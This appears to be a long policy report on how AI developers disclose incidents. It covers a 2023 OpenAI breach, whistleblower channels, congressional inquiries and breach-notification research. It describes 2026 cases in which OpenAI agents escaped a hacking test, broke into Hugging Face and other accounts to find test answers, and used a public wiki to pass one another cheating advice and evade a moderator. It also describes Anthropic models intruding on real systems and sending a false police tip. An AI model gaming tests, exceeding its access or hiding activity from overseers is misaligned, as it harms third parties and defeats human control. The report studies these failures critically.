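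The charge is an allegation, and the engineer's lawyers have asked the public to withhold judgement, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026). Prosecutors say meetings in the room often covered proprietary research, product plans and dealings with governments. The 2023 hacker took some of the same kinds of information from the forum.

This time the FBI was involved within nine days. The complaint draws on OpenAI's security footage and its staff's examination of the recorder, so the company evidently shared evidence with investigators, although the date it first contacted them is not public. OpenAI also confirmed the discovery, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

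The case also shows a good reason to tell the police before the public, since an announcement on 30 September might have warned the engineer off. Prosecutors allege that on 5 October he went back to the room and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, OpenAI's security staff opened a bag he had left elsewhere and found a second, similar recorder.

A hidden recorder is obvious evidence of spying, and the suspect worked in the building. A remote intrusion like the one in 2023 is harder to judge, so the recorder case does not show that OpenAI now reports every theft to the FBI.

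When a breach affects users, OpenAI has been quick to announce it. In November 2025 an attacker copied data from Mixpanel, a company that analysed how people used OpenAI's website for developers. Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI published a notice the next day. The stolen data included some developers' names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no passwords or conversations. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel after the breach.

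In spring 2026, OpenAI downloaded a compromised version of Axios, a software package unrelated to the news site Axios. The company replaced the certificates that identify its Mac applications as genuine and urged users to update, according to Hackread. Both notices fit OpenAI's apparent rule of telling the people directly affected.

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a rival of OpenAI, had left a database containing users' conversations and secret keys open to the internet. They told DeepSeek and published their findings after it closed the database.

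### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-documented control incident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped an internal test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it within days, on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company did not yet know whether customer data was affected or which AI model had carried out the attack, but it had already reported the incident to law enforcement. OpenAI had not told the police or the public about its breach in 2023.

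OpenAI published a statement five days later, on 21 July, the same day it told Hugging Face. A security alert on 19 July had led its staff to the agents' activity, and they connected it to Hugging Face the next day. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

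OpenAI announced the connection one day after making it, which is fast, but it had missed earlier signs. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May an internal team saw agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about such activity, and the staff on call decided the test could continue, as Sabin reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

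On 5 July, after the agents overloaded an internal service, OpenAI declared a security incident. The people in charge of it did not know about the agents' messages or understand what they meant. They made repairs and resumed testing, and the agents found another way to the internet within days.

None of this was in the first statement. There, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which was true of the July alert but gave a flattering picture. More details followed in stages:

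- On 28 July OpenAI added seven short points, including that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face published a 23-page report at about the same time, as Fortune (2026) noted.
- On 5 August OpenAI researchers said that the agents had broken into the company's own testing infrastructure weeks before they attacked Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).
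- On 26 August the company published a full technical report, with the warnings it had missed.

Within days of the first statement, industry executives had demanded such a report. OpenAI promised one on 24 July but gave no publication date, according to Fortune (2026). Five weeks is not long for an investigation of this size, and a company that waits for complete information before saying anything leaves others exposed. But when a company publishes in stages, the first version gets the most attention and may be the least complete.

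According to the final report, the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

OpenAI said that the incident did not affect its customers' data. Under the reasoning its executives used in 2023, the damage to its own systems would have been an internal matter, but the company published an account of it. The damage would have been hard to leave out because the attack on Hugging Face, which was part of the same event, was already public.

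### The limits of the outside review

OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They examined why the models had behaved as they did and published their own findings on 26 August.

OpenAI set the terms of the review. According to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), the review covered roughly the week of the breach, and the researchers had only a few days at OpenAI's offices. It left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after the period it covered.

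Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said that these terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal pointed to a conflict of interest, because groups like METR depend on developers for access to their models and have to consider how much scrutiny they can apply without losing that access. He wanted dozens of investigators who had no such relationship with developers and as much time and access as they needed. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, also objected to the narrow scope.

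A few days is very little time to review thousands of pages of logs, but the scope of the outside reviews was probably a greater limitation. The METR and Redwood researchers were there to study the models' behaviour, and the security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check what the models had done on its network and elsewhere. Neither task required finding out which managers had heard the warnings of May and June, or why they had not acted, so the public has mainly OpenAI's own account of those points.

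State officials may be able to test it. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for evidence, and attorneys general in other states asked the company to preserve its documents.

### The German wiki

OpenAI handled another control incident much less openly. In May and June 2026, its agents used DSEwiki, a German website for programmers, to pass one another answers to test questions and advice on cheating. Anyone can edit the site, so the agents did not have to break in. They made thousands of edits, some under names such as "OpenAIResearcher", to a site that had received about 20 in the previous ten years.

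SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) gives the most precise dates. The agents made their first successful edit on 24 May. In June a moderator noticed and began deleting the pages, and the agents created backups. On 21 June someone visited the site from OpenAI's office network in San Francisco, browsing as a person would. The edits stopped the next day.

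The Nightingale Collective, the group of independent researchers who pieced this together, concluded that OpenAI's staff had probably discovered the agents and stopped them. The timing supports that conclusion but cannot show how many people at OpenAI knew or how senior they were.

The group published its report on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed the episode the next day, after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but this did not address the accusation about executives. OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the edits.

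OpenAI may have told a regulator before it told the public. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when. After the attack on Hugging Face, Casar and Pat Ryan, another member of Congress, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company had refused to answer.

OpenAI explained its silence by saying that it had treated misalignment, meaning an AI system's failure to follow human intentions, as a research question. It normally described such behaviour in research publications and in the documents that accompany new models, and it saw the wiki as another example of behaviour it had already described. It had treated the Hugging Face intrusion as a security incident because the intrusion compromised the security of two companies.

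The direct harm was small, mostly a mess for volunteers to clean up. But the agents' behaviour on the wiki closely resembled their behaviour before the attack on Hugging Face, when they also used an unapproved message board to share ways of cheating. OpenAI seems to have found the wiki edits about three weeks before that attack. A short public warning in June would have given other developers a reason to check their own tests.

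### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic's response in July shows that such a warning can work. After OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic discloses that Claude hacked three organizations during internal tests* (2026). Among 141,006 test runs, it found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. These runs affected three organisations, and the earliest was in April, as Willison (2026) noted on his blog.

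Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's statement, and urged other developers to carry out similar reviews. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed the intrusions, according to Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026). Anthropic could therefore probably have kept at least those two incidents secret. That summer, Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

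In October Anthropic reported more unintended actions. In one test, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model used the real form, which it found on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Hoefer writes that Anthropic itself told the government about the episode.

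In July, another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic did not detect the message until late September and told the police in early October. The police complained that Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it.

Almost all of that delay came before Anthropic knew what had happened. The complaint is still fair, because Anthropic ran the test and was responsible for watching it. A false tip can waste officers' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person, and the recipient can't easily tell that a machine wrote it.

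### Why control incidents dominate the debate

Control incidents often leave evidence outside the company. Hugging Face had its own logs, the wiki kept a history of every edit, and the Philadelphia police had the false tip. But when someone copies a developer's research notes, the developer is usually the only victim and may be the only one besides the thief who knows.

OpenAI's role was also different. In 2023 it was the victim of a crime, and critics could blame it only for weak security and its silence. When its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI was the source of the harm, so outsiders harmed by the attack could demand an explanation and prosecutors could ask whether the company had broken the law.

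Control incidents are also relevant to a larger fear that people may be unable to restrain future AI systems. OpenAI called the Hugging Face intrusion a "warning shot" and said its models were now skilled enough to create a real possibility of losing control. A stolen method may help a competitor or a hostile state, but it is not evidence of whether people can restrain future systems.

Finally, developers have been finding many control incidents at once. They test huge numbers of agents and have begun to search the records, so when one company discloses an incident, others find incidents of their own. Thefts of research are not discovered this way, because a developer cannot detect a theft at a rival by searching its own logs.

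This attention has improved reporting of what AI systems do. It has done less to improve reporting of thefts by people, even though people and AI systems can exploit the same weaknesses. For example, an intruder and an AI agent that has escaped its limits could both use an employee's account with wide access.

### How long the delays were

The table compares these cases with the 2023 breach. The last column shows the time from when the developer knew, or apparently knew, of the incident to the first public account that identified it as that developer's.

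| Case | When it happened | Who found it | Who heard in private | Who made it public | Delay after the developer knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft from OpenAI's forum | Early 2023 | Not known; OpenAI knew by April 2023 | OpenAI's staff and board | *The New York Times*, 4 July 2024 | About 15 months |
| Data theft at Mixpanel | November 2025 | Mixpanel, 9 November | OpenAI, which received the data on 25 November | OpenAI, 26 November | 1 day after it received the data |
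| Hacktron's access to OpenAI's code | 25 July 2026 | Hacktron | OpenAI, 25 July | Hacktron, 17 September | 54 days |
| Recorder at OpenAI (alleged spying) | About 28 September 2026 | OpenAI's staff, about 30 September | The FBI, by 9 October | The Justice Department, 13 October | About 13 days |
| Agents' first escape within OpenAI's systems | From May 2026 | An OpenAI team, late May | Not known | OpenAI, 5 August | About 10 weeks |
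| Intrusion at Hugging Face | July 2026 | Hugging Face, mid-July; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | Law enforcement, by 16 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July | 1 day |
| German wiki | 24 May to 22 June 2026 | A moderator, in June; OpenAI apparently by 21 June | The European Commission, date unknown | Independent researchers and Reuters, early September | About 11 weeks |
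| Anthropic's three intrusions | From April 2026 | Anthropic, after 21 July | Apparently the organisations affected | Anthropic, 30 July | At most 9 days |
| False tip to the police | July 2026 | Anthropic, late September | The police, early October | Anthropic, October | Probably under 3 weeks |

Every later delay in the table is much shorter than the 15-month delay after the 2023 forum breach, but the table can include only incidents that became public. If a developer suffered a theft in 2025 and has told nobody, the table omits it even though its delay is still growing. A similar table made before July 2024 would have omitted the forum breach.

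Slow detection explains much of the delay before outsiders learned of these incidents. Anthropic took over three months to find its earliest intrusion, then published within nine days. A rule requiring companies to report within a few days of discovering an incident would have changed little in that case. OpenAI had not monitored its models' reasoning during the tests in which agents breached Hugging Face. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

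Staff also have to recognise when an alert is important. OpenAI now expects those who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It has also promised clearer rules on when to pass concerns to senior people. Such rules might have helped in June 2026, when the staff on call let the test continue.

### OpenAI's misalignment framework

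When OpenAI confirmed the wiki episode, it promised a framework for disclosing misalignment, and it published one within two weeks along with six reports on its models' behaviour. According to *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training* (Kovacs, 2026), the reports describe models that used leaked keys to other people's services, uploaded data publicly and got round limits on their network access.

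The framework covers events in which a model behaves in a misaligned way. OpenAI had said beforehand that it wanted a standard for behaviour in training, testing and ordinary use, including cases that do not resemble a security incident but reveal something about how a model acts. By that description, an event could deserve a report even if it caused no injury or damage. The state laws on critical safety incidents set a much higher threshold.

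The framework is voluntary and relies heavily on OpenAI's judgement. The company has to find the behaviour in its own records and decide whether it was misalignment or an ordinary software fault, and it can change the framework later. How OpenAI classifies an incident affects whether it announces it. It announced the Hugging Face intrusion as a security incident, but treated the wiki episode as research and did not announce it.

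A theft like that of 2023 falls outside the framework's subject, because a person read the forum and no model misbehaved. Suppose the same posts left the company in three different ways:

| How the posts got out (invented cases) | Misalignment? |
|---|---|
| A hacker logs in and copies them | No |
| A hacker tells an AI agent to copy them, and the agent obeys | Probably not, since the agent did as its user asked |
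| OpenAI's own agent, working on another task, uploads them to a public website | Yes |

OpenAI would lose the same secrets in each case, but only the third clearly belongs in a misalignment report. The federal guidance of October 2026 makes a similar distinction. Under it, Hoefer explains, an agent's action does not count as a control incident if a hostile person's instructions were the primary cause.

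Another OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, covers external reporting in its section on critical safety incidents. That provision is also unlikely to lead the company to announce that someone had copied research notes.

The misalignment framework appeared in the same week as Hacktron's account of accessing the code repository. OpenAI published six reports on what its models had done, but it was outsiders who revealed that people had been able to reach its algorithmic secrets.

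### Has practice improved?

OpenAI defended its silence about the wiki by arguing that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting misalignment. This is partly true. American law did not require a report, and the federal government did not define a control incident until October. Developers also see odd behaviour in tests all the time, and publishing every instance would make the important ones harder to find.

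The lack of an industry standard does not explain OpenAI's eleven weeks of silence. There was no standard in July either, yet OpenAI admitted its role at Hugging Face within a day of making the connection. Anthropic disclosed its three intrusions nine days later without waiting for common rules. OpenAI also did not need a standard to apologise to the wiki's moderators or to answer two members of Congress who had asked about similar cases.

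OpenAI also didn't mention the wiki in its update of 28 July, which would have been a natural place to do so. The company said there that it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the attack on Hugging Face. That may well have been correct, because the agents had not broken into the wiki. But OpenAI had apparently known about the wiki for five weeks by then, and readers trying to judge how often its agents overstepped would have wanted to hear about it.

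Critics replied that a voluntary standard would not be enough. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, said that existing American transparency laws would not cover these events and that lawmakers should expand them. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU, and whether that proved the need for mandatory rules. OpenAI promised its framework only after outsiders had exposed the wiki episode, which supports the critics on one point: the company's own judgement had not been enough to produce the disclosure.

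Developers have nevertheless become better at handling control incidents. The best evidence is that they have disclosed incidents outsiders would probably not have discovered, such as Anthropic's intrusions into two organisations that had not noticed them. OpenAI's six reports are also evidence of improvement, although it published them under pressure.

There is less evidence of improvement in the handling of research thefts. The recorder case suggests that OpenAI is now more willing to work with the FBI, at least when it has a suspect and a physical device. OpenAI repaired its systems within a day of Hacktron's report, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that a wider security effort had found and fixed other serious problems. But if a hacker copied posts from an internal forum today, none of OpenAI's known commitments would clearly require it to tell the public.

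## How do outsiders learn what a company keeps to itself?

The public knows about the 2023 breach because two people described it anonymously to *The New York Times*. Employees can now report to several authorities with some legal protection, outside assessors work inside OpenAI and Anthropic, and members of Congress regularly send both companies questions. The table shows what would likely have happened if each channel had existed in its present form in April 2023, when OpenAI told its staff about the breach.

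| Channel | Would it have revealed the breach? | When | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous sources in the press | Yes, as happened | After about 15 months | The public |
| Employees' reports to the authorities | Only if an employee chose to make one | From April 2023 | The FBI or another agency, in confidence |
| OpenAI's internal reporting channels | No | Not applicable | Executives and directors, who already knew |
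| Embedded outside assessors | Perhaps to the assessors, but probably not in their published reports | From April 2023 | The assessors |
| Questions from Congress | Not before the press did | After July 2024 | Lawmakers, if OpenAI answered |

### Leaks to the press

The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know the secret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a newspaper wants two sources, and that each of the *n* people who know has a probability *p* of 0.2 per cent of telling a reporter within a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least two sources is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* − *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1).

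| People who know (invented) | Chance that at least one speaks within a year | Chance that at least two do |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 55% | 19% |
| 10 | 2% | 0.02% |

The table's exact figures mean little because real employees talk to each other, but the gap between its rows is large. The public probably found out about the breach because OpenAI told its whole staff, and executives who want to keep a breach secret can tell fewer people.

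People who leak also risk losing their jobs, and the company can sue them for breaking a non-disclosure agreement, a promise to keep its information confidential.

### The Right to Warn letter and OpenAI's exit terms

Until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned that April, said the paperwork made clear that he would lose the equity he had already earned if he did not sign within 60 days. He refused. After the press reported these terms, OpenAI said it would not enforce them.

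On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) reprinted the letter for a Senate subcommittee.

The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell civil society. Employees could fill the gap, but confidentiality agreements stopped them, and ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks were not yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

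- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away vested equity;
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to let employees raise such concerns publicly too, provided they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

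Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected to the last principle. He thought it would let safety staff disclose whatever they judged necessary, and that colleagues would stop including them in sensitive discussions. His objection is strong for technical information but weaker for a breach, because an employee can disclose the break-in without revealing what the intruder read.

At least two signers, Kokotajlo and Saunders, worked at OpenAI in April 2023, but the letter does not mention the breach.

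In July 2024, whistleblowers told the SEC that OpenAI's severance and non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). They said the agreements required employees to give up their right to whistleblower awards and to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

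SEC rules forbid companies, even those without listed shares, from obstructing reports to the agency about possible securities violations. In September 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over similar separation agreements. The agency does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI.

### What whistleblower law protects

California's main whistleblower statute protects employees who tell a government agency or a superior about something they reasonably believe breaks the law. OpenAI's silence apparently broke no law, so an employee who complained only about the silence would not have had this protection.

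But the break-in itself was a crime, and California courts have applied the statute to offences by people other than the employer. In 2015 an appeals court upheld an award to a dental worker whose employer fired her after she told the police that a colleague might have stolen her ring. A 2016 federal law also protects people who reveal a trade secret to an official in confidence, solely to report a suspected offence.

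An OpenAI employee could therefore probably have called the FBI in April 2023 with some legal protection, though neither law protects a person who goes to a newspaper. No published account mentions an employee calling the FBI. Employees may have assumed that the company had already reported the breach, or accepted the executives' view that it did not threaten national security.

California's SB 53 added protections for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the act. The theft of some forum posts would rarely meet either condition, and many of the engineers who heard about the 2023 breach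 would not have been covered. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

A federal bill would fit the case much better. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, after criticising OpenAI's agreements in a letter to the company which said that restrictive agreements hinder oversight and silence employees (Grassley, 2024). The bill would protect people who report a security failure that could let a foreign entity acquire advanced AI technology, including by theft. The employees who feared Chinese espionage in 2023 could have relied on that clause in reporting to a federal agency or Congress. Neither chamber appears to have passed the bill.

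### OpenAI's policy on raising concerns

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) tells employees they may always report concerns to an outside authority without notifying the company first. It names the SEC, law enforcement agencies, Congress and the California attorney general's hotline. It promises protection from retaliation to anyone who reports in good faith.

Under the same policy, unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including leaks to the media, is misconduct. OpenAI could discipline the Times's two sources under that rule if they still worked there and it could identify them. The policy has an exception for the European Union, where the law sometimes protects people who go public, for instance if they have already reported a breach of EU law and nobody has acted in time.

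OpenAI's internal reporting channels would have done little in 2023. Employees can report anonymously, and the compliance team can refer a safety concern to senior leaders or a board committee. But the team may also close the matter if it finds that the decision "has been or is being made with appropriate stakeholder involvement". OpenAI's executives had decided not to disclose the breach publicly, and the board knew about it, so the team would probably have closed a complaint.

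### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. The company said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It called their conduct a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

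The researchers dispute this. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that reviewed it. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the intrusion.

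The three gave their fullest account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, say that:

- Korbak tried to follow OpenAI's policies, which the company was still developing during the investigation;
- Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared;
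- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting, asked for the access to end, and accidentally opened a sensitive message because the IT department had not removed it. She reported this within minutes.

They also denied leaking information about OpenAI's Astra models to the press.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes another possible reason. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, which also took part in the Hugging Face review. If that is right, OpenAI had a legitimate worry, because it could not check what had left the company. Its January policy also lists using unapproved communication channels as misconduct. But the researchers say they never gave confidential information to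 outsiders, and OpenAI has published no evidence that they did.

As with Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024, outsiders cannot tell which side is right. The case still shows a gap in the January policy, which protects reports to public authorities but not an employee who tells too much to private organisations such as METR and Redwood. Korbak and his colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups, which would help even if the dismissals were justified.

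The three also fear that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak, which is plausible but hard to measure. People have not stopped talking to reporters altogether. Reuters published its article on OpenAI's security lapses after the dismissals, though some of its sources may have spoken earlier.

### Outside assessors

Developers have recently begun to let outsiders work inside their companies for longer periods. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes employee-like access for six METR staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

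OpenAI followed in November with embedded assessments by four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Such access could improve greatly on the few days outside researchers had for the Hugging Face review.

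Whether these assessors would learn of a security breach depends on whom the company told. An assessor with an employee's access might have heard about OpenAI's breach at the April 2023 staff meeting. If only a few executives and security engineers had known, the assessor would probably have heard nothing. The four organisations mainly study how AI models behave, which gives them no reason to search login records for an intruder.

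Even an assessor who learned of a breach might not be able to report it publicly. At OpenAI, a theft of research notes could fall outside the assessment's agreed scope, and the company could argue that an unannounced breach is confidential information. Anthropic's right to redact is narrower, so its assessors might have a better chance of reporting one.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside large banks. Examiners have more authority, because they are public officials with a legal right to see the bank's records, and the bank cannot send them away. METR's staff are there because Anthropic invited them. However, they can tell the public more, since examiners generally have to keep their findings confidential.

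### Questions from Congress

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, weeks after his company told its staff about the breach. No senator appears to have asked him whether anyone had broken into OpenAI's systems.

On 22 July 2024, five US senators cited the Times report in a letter to Altman, published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2024). They asked whether employees had raised concerns about cybersecurity, and how OpenAI would stop criminals or foreign adversaries from stealing its models, research or intellectual property. They did not ask what the hacker had taken or why the company had not told the FBI.

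OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered nine days later. He said employees had ways to raise safety concerns and promised not to enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024). NDTV's account of the reply contains nothing about the breach. In August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked for more information about whistleblower protections, as The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI’s safety record* (2024) reported.

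Lawmakers asked much more detailed questions after the Hugging Face intrusion. On 10 August 2026, Representative Greg Casar and 28 other House members sent OpenAI 23 questions (Office of Representative Casar, 2026). They asked how often in the past year a model inside the company had overstepped its limits, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to a government, an affected party or the public. They also asked what internal rules the company has for when staff must report such an incident to leaders, the police or other developers.

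OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient, writing that it gave no count of the events and named no law enforcement or government agency that OpenAI had informed. But OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office of the intrusion.

The reply also had a footnote that mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but did not describe them. This may have referred to the agents' use of the German wiki, which OpenAI confirmed only five days later. Anthropic did not answer the question about past events either, according to the Office of Representative Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

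A letter from individual members of Congress has no legal force. Committees can issue subpoenas, but the majority party controls them, and Casar's Democrats are in the minority. As of 10 August, The Next Web had counted several letters to AI companies but no hearings or subpoenas.

An inquiry by the majority could go further. On 9 September the Republican senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into how OpenAI handled the intrusion, as Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. He accused the company of redacting important details and asked for internal communications by 1 October. A company can leave an incident out of a letter more easily than remove every trace of it from internal messages. OpenAI told CyberScoop that it had already investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

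The same day, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked about earlier containment failures and the restrictions on outside investigators, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. On 29 October, 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three dismissed researchers had shared, with whom, and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

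The 23 questions Casar asked in August were about what AI models had done, so OpenAI could have answered them all in full without mentioning that a person had stolen its research.

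## Do disclosure duties work in other fields?

Laws that make companies disclose thefts of personal data have probably reduced identity theft a little, but researchers disagree about whether the effect lasted. Aviation's confidential reporting system has revealed many hazards, though nobody has shown how many accidents it has prevented. Some of these findings apply to AI developers, but the theft of research differs in important ways from both the theft of personal data and aviation hazards.

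### Laws on stolen personal data

In July 2003 California became the first US state to require companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. The other states followed at different times up to 2018, so researchers can compare states that had a law with states that did not yet.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, made this comparison using identity thefts that victims reported to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009. They allowed for lasting differences between states, national trends, income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud. They found that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by 6.1 per cent on average.

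The size of the effect is uncertain. In *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, the security expert Schneier reports that an early version of the study, with data up to 2007, found a fall in identity theft of only 2 per cent. A later draft by Romanosky and colleagues put the fall at 5.7 per cent, plausibly between about 2 and 10 per cent, and found no sign that stricter laws worked better. Many victims never report the crime, and publicity about a new law may prompt more of them to report it, which would hide part of the benefit. The researchers tried to allow for this by counting newspaper articles about identity theft.

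Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found a similar early fall, of about 5 per cent between 2005 and 2010, but no significant change over the whole period from 2005 to 2019. They also examined a non-profit organisation's breach records and found no significant fall in the number of breaches or stolen records after states passed their laws. They call this a precise finding of no effect, but their margins of error are fairly wide. For the number of breaches, the range runs from a fall of about 24 per cent to a rise of about 21 per cent.

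Romanosky and colleagues studied identity theft instead of counting breaches because a law that makes companies report breaches adds to the known total even if fewer breaches happen. Other researchers, who compared companies instead of states, have found fewer breaches after the laws took effect, so it is still unclear whether the laws work.

In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari (2024) examined which parts of the laws make a difference. Kesari compared states that adopted a given rule with a weighted mix of states without it, chosen to match the adopters' earlier record of identity theft.

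| What the law requires or allows | Estimated change in reported identity theft |
|---|---|
| Companies must disclose the theft of encrypted data if the thief also got the key | −11.5% |
| Companies must tell a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Companies must notify people by a fixed deadline | −9.3% |
| Companies must tell credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Companies must tell the people affected (the basic duty) | −5.6% |
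| Victims can sue | −3.4% |
| Companies must disclose even breaches they consider low-risk | +4.9% |

The increase in the last row is surprising, possibly because people who receive many notices about harmless breaches stop reading them. The FTC's data cover only about twenty years, which leaves few years before each rule for a good comparison. States may also have adopted several rules at once, which would make it hard to separate their effects.

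Breach disclosure laws were also supposed to make companies invest in security. Murciano-Goroff (2019) tested this in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*, using records of the web server software that 213,810 companies ran. Companies with older software were more likely to suffer a breach. California's law led companies based there to run software that was 1.8 to 2.8 per cent newer than it would otherwise have been, a difference of about ten days on average. Among the 1,000 most popular websites, the difference was about a month.

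The effect is modest, though the study may understate it. The law also covered companies outside California with Californian customers, so some companies in the comparison group had the same reason to improve. Updating a web server is also only a small part of a company's security.

The fear of losing customers, which legislators expected would make companies improve security, may be exaggerated. In September 2014 the hardware chain Home Depot admitted that criminals had stolen 56 million card numbers. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) examines debit card sales at 302 Home Depot stores over 20 weeks. It assumes that angry customers could easily switch at the 188 stores with a branch of the rival chain Lowe's within three miles. Sales at those stores did not fall compared with the other 114. The sales estimate is imprecise and consistent with a fall of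 up to about 16 per cent. The estimate for the number of visits is more precise and makes a fall of more than about 5 per cent unlikely.

### Disclosure to investors

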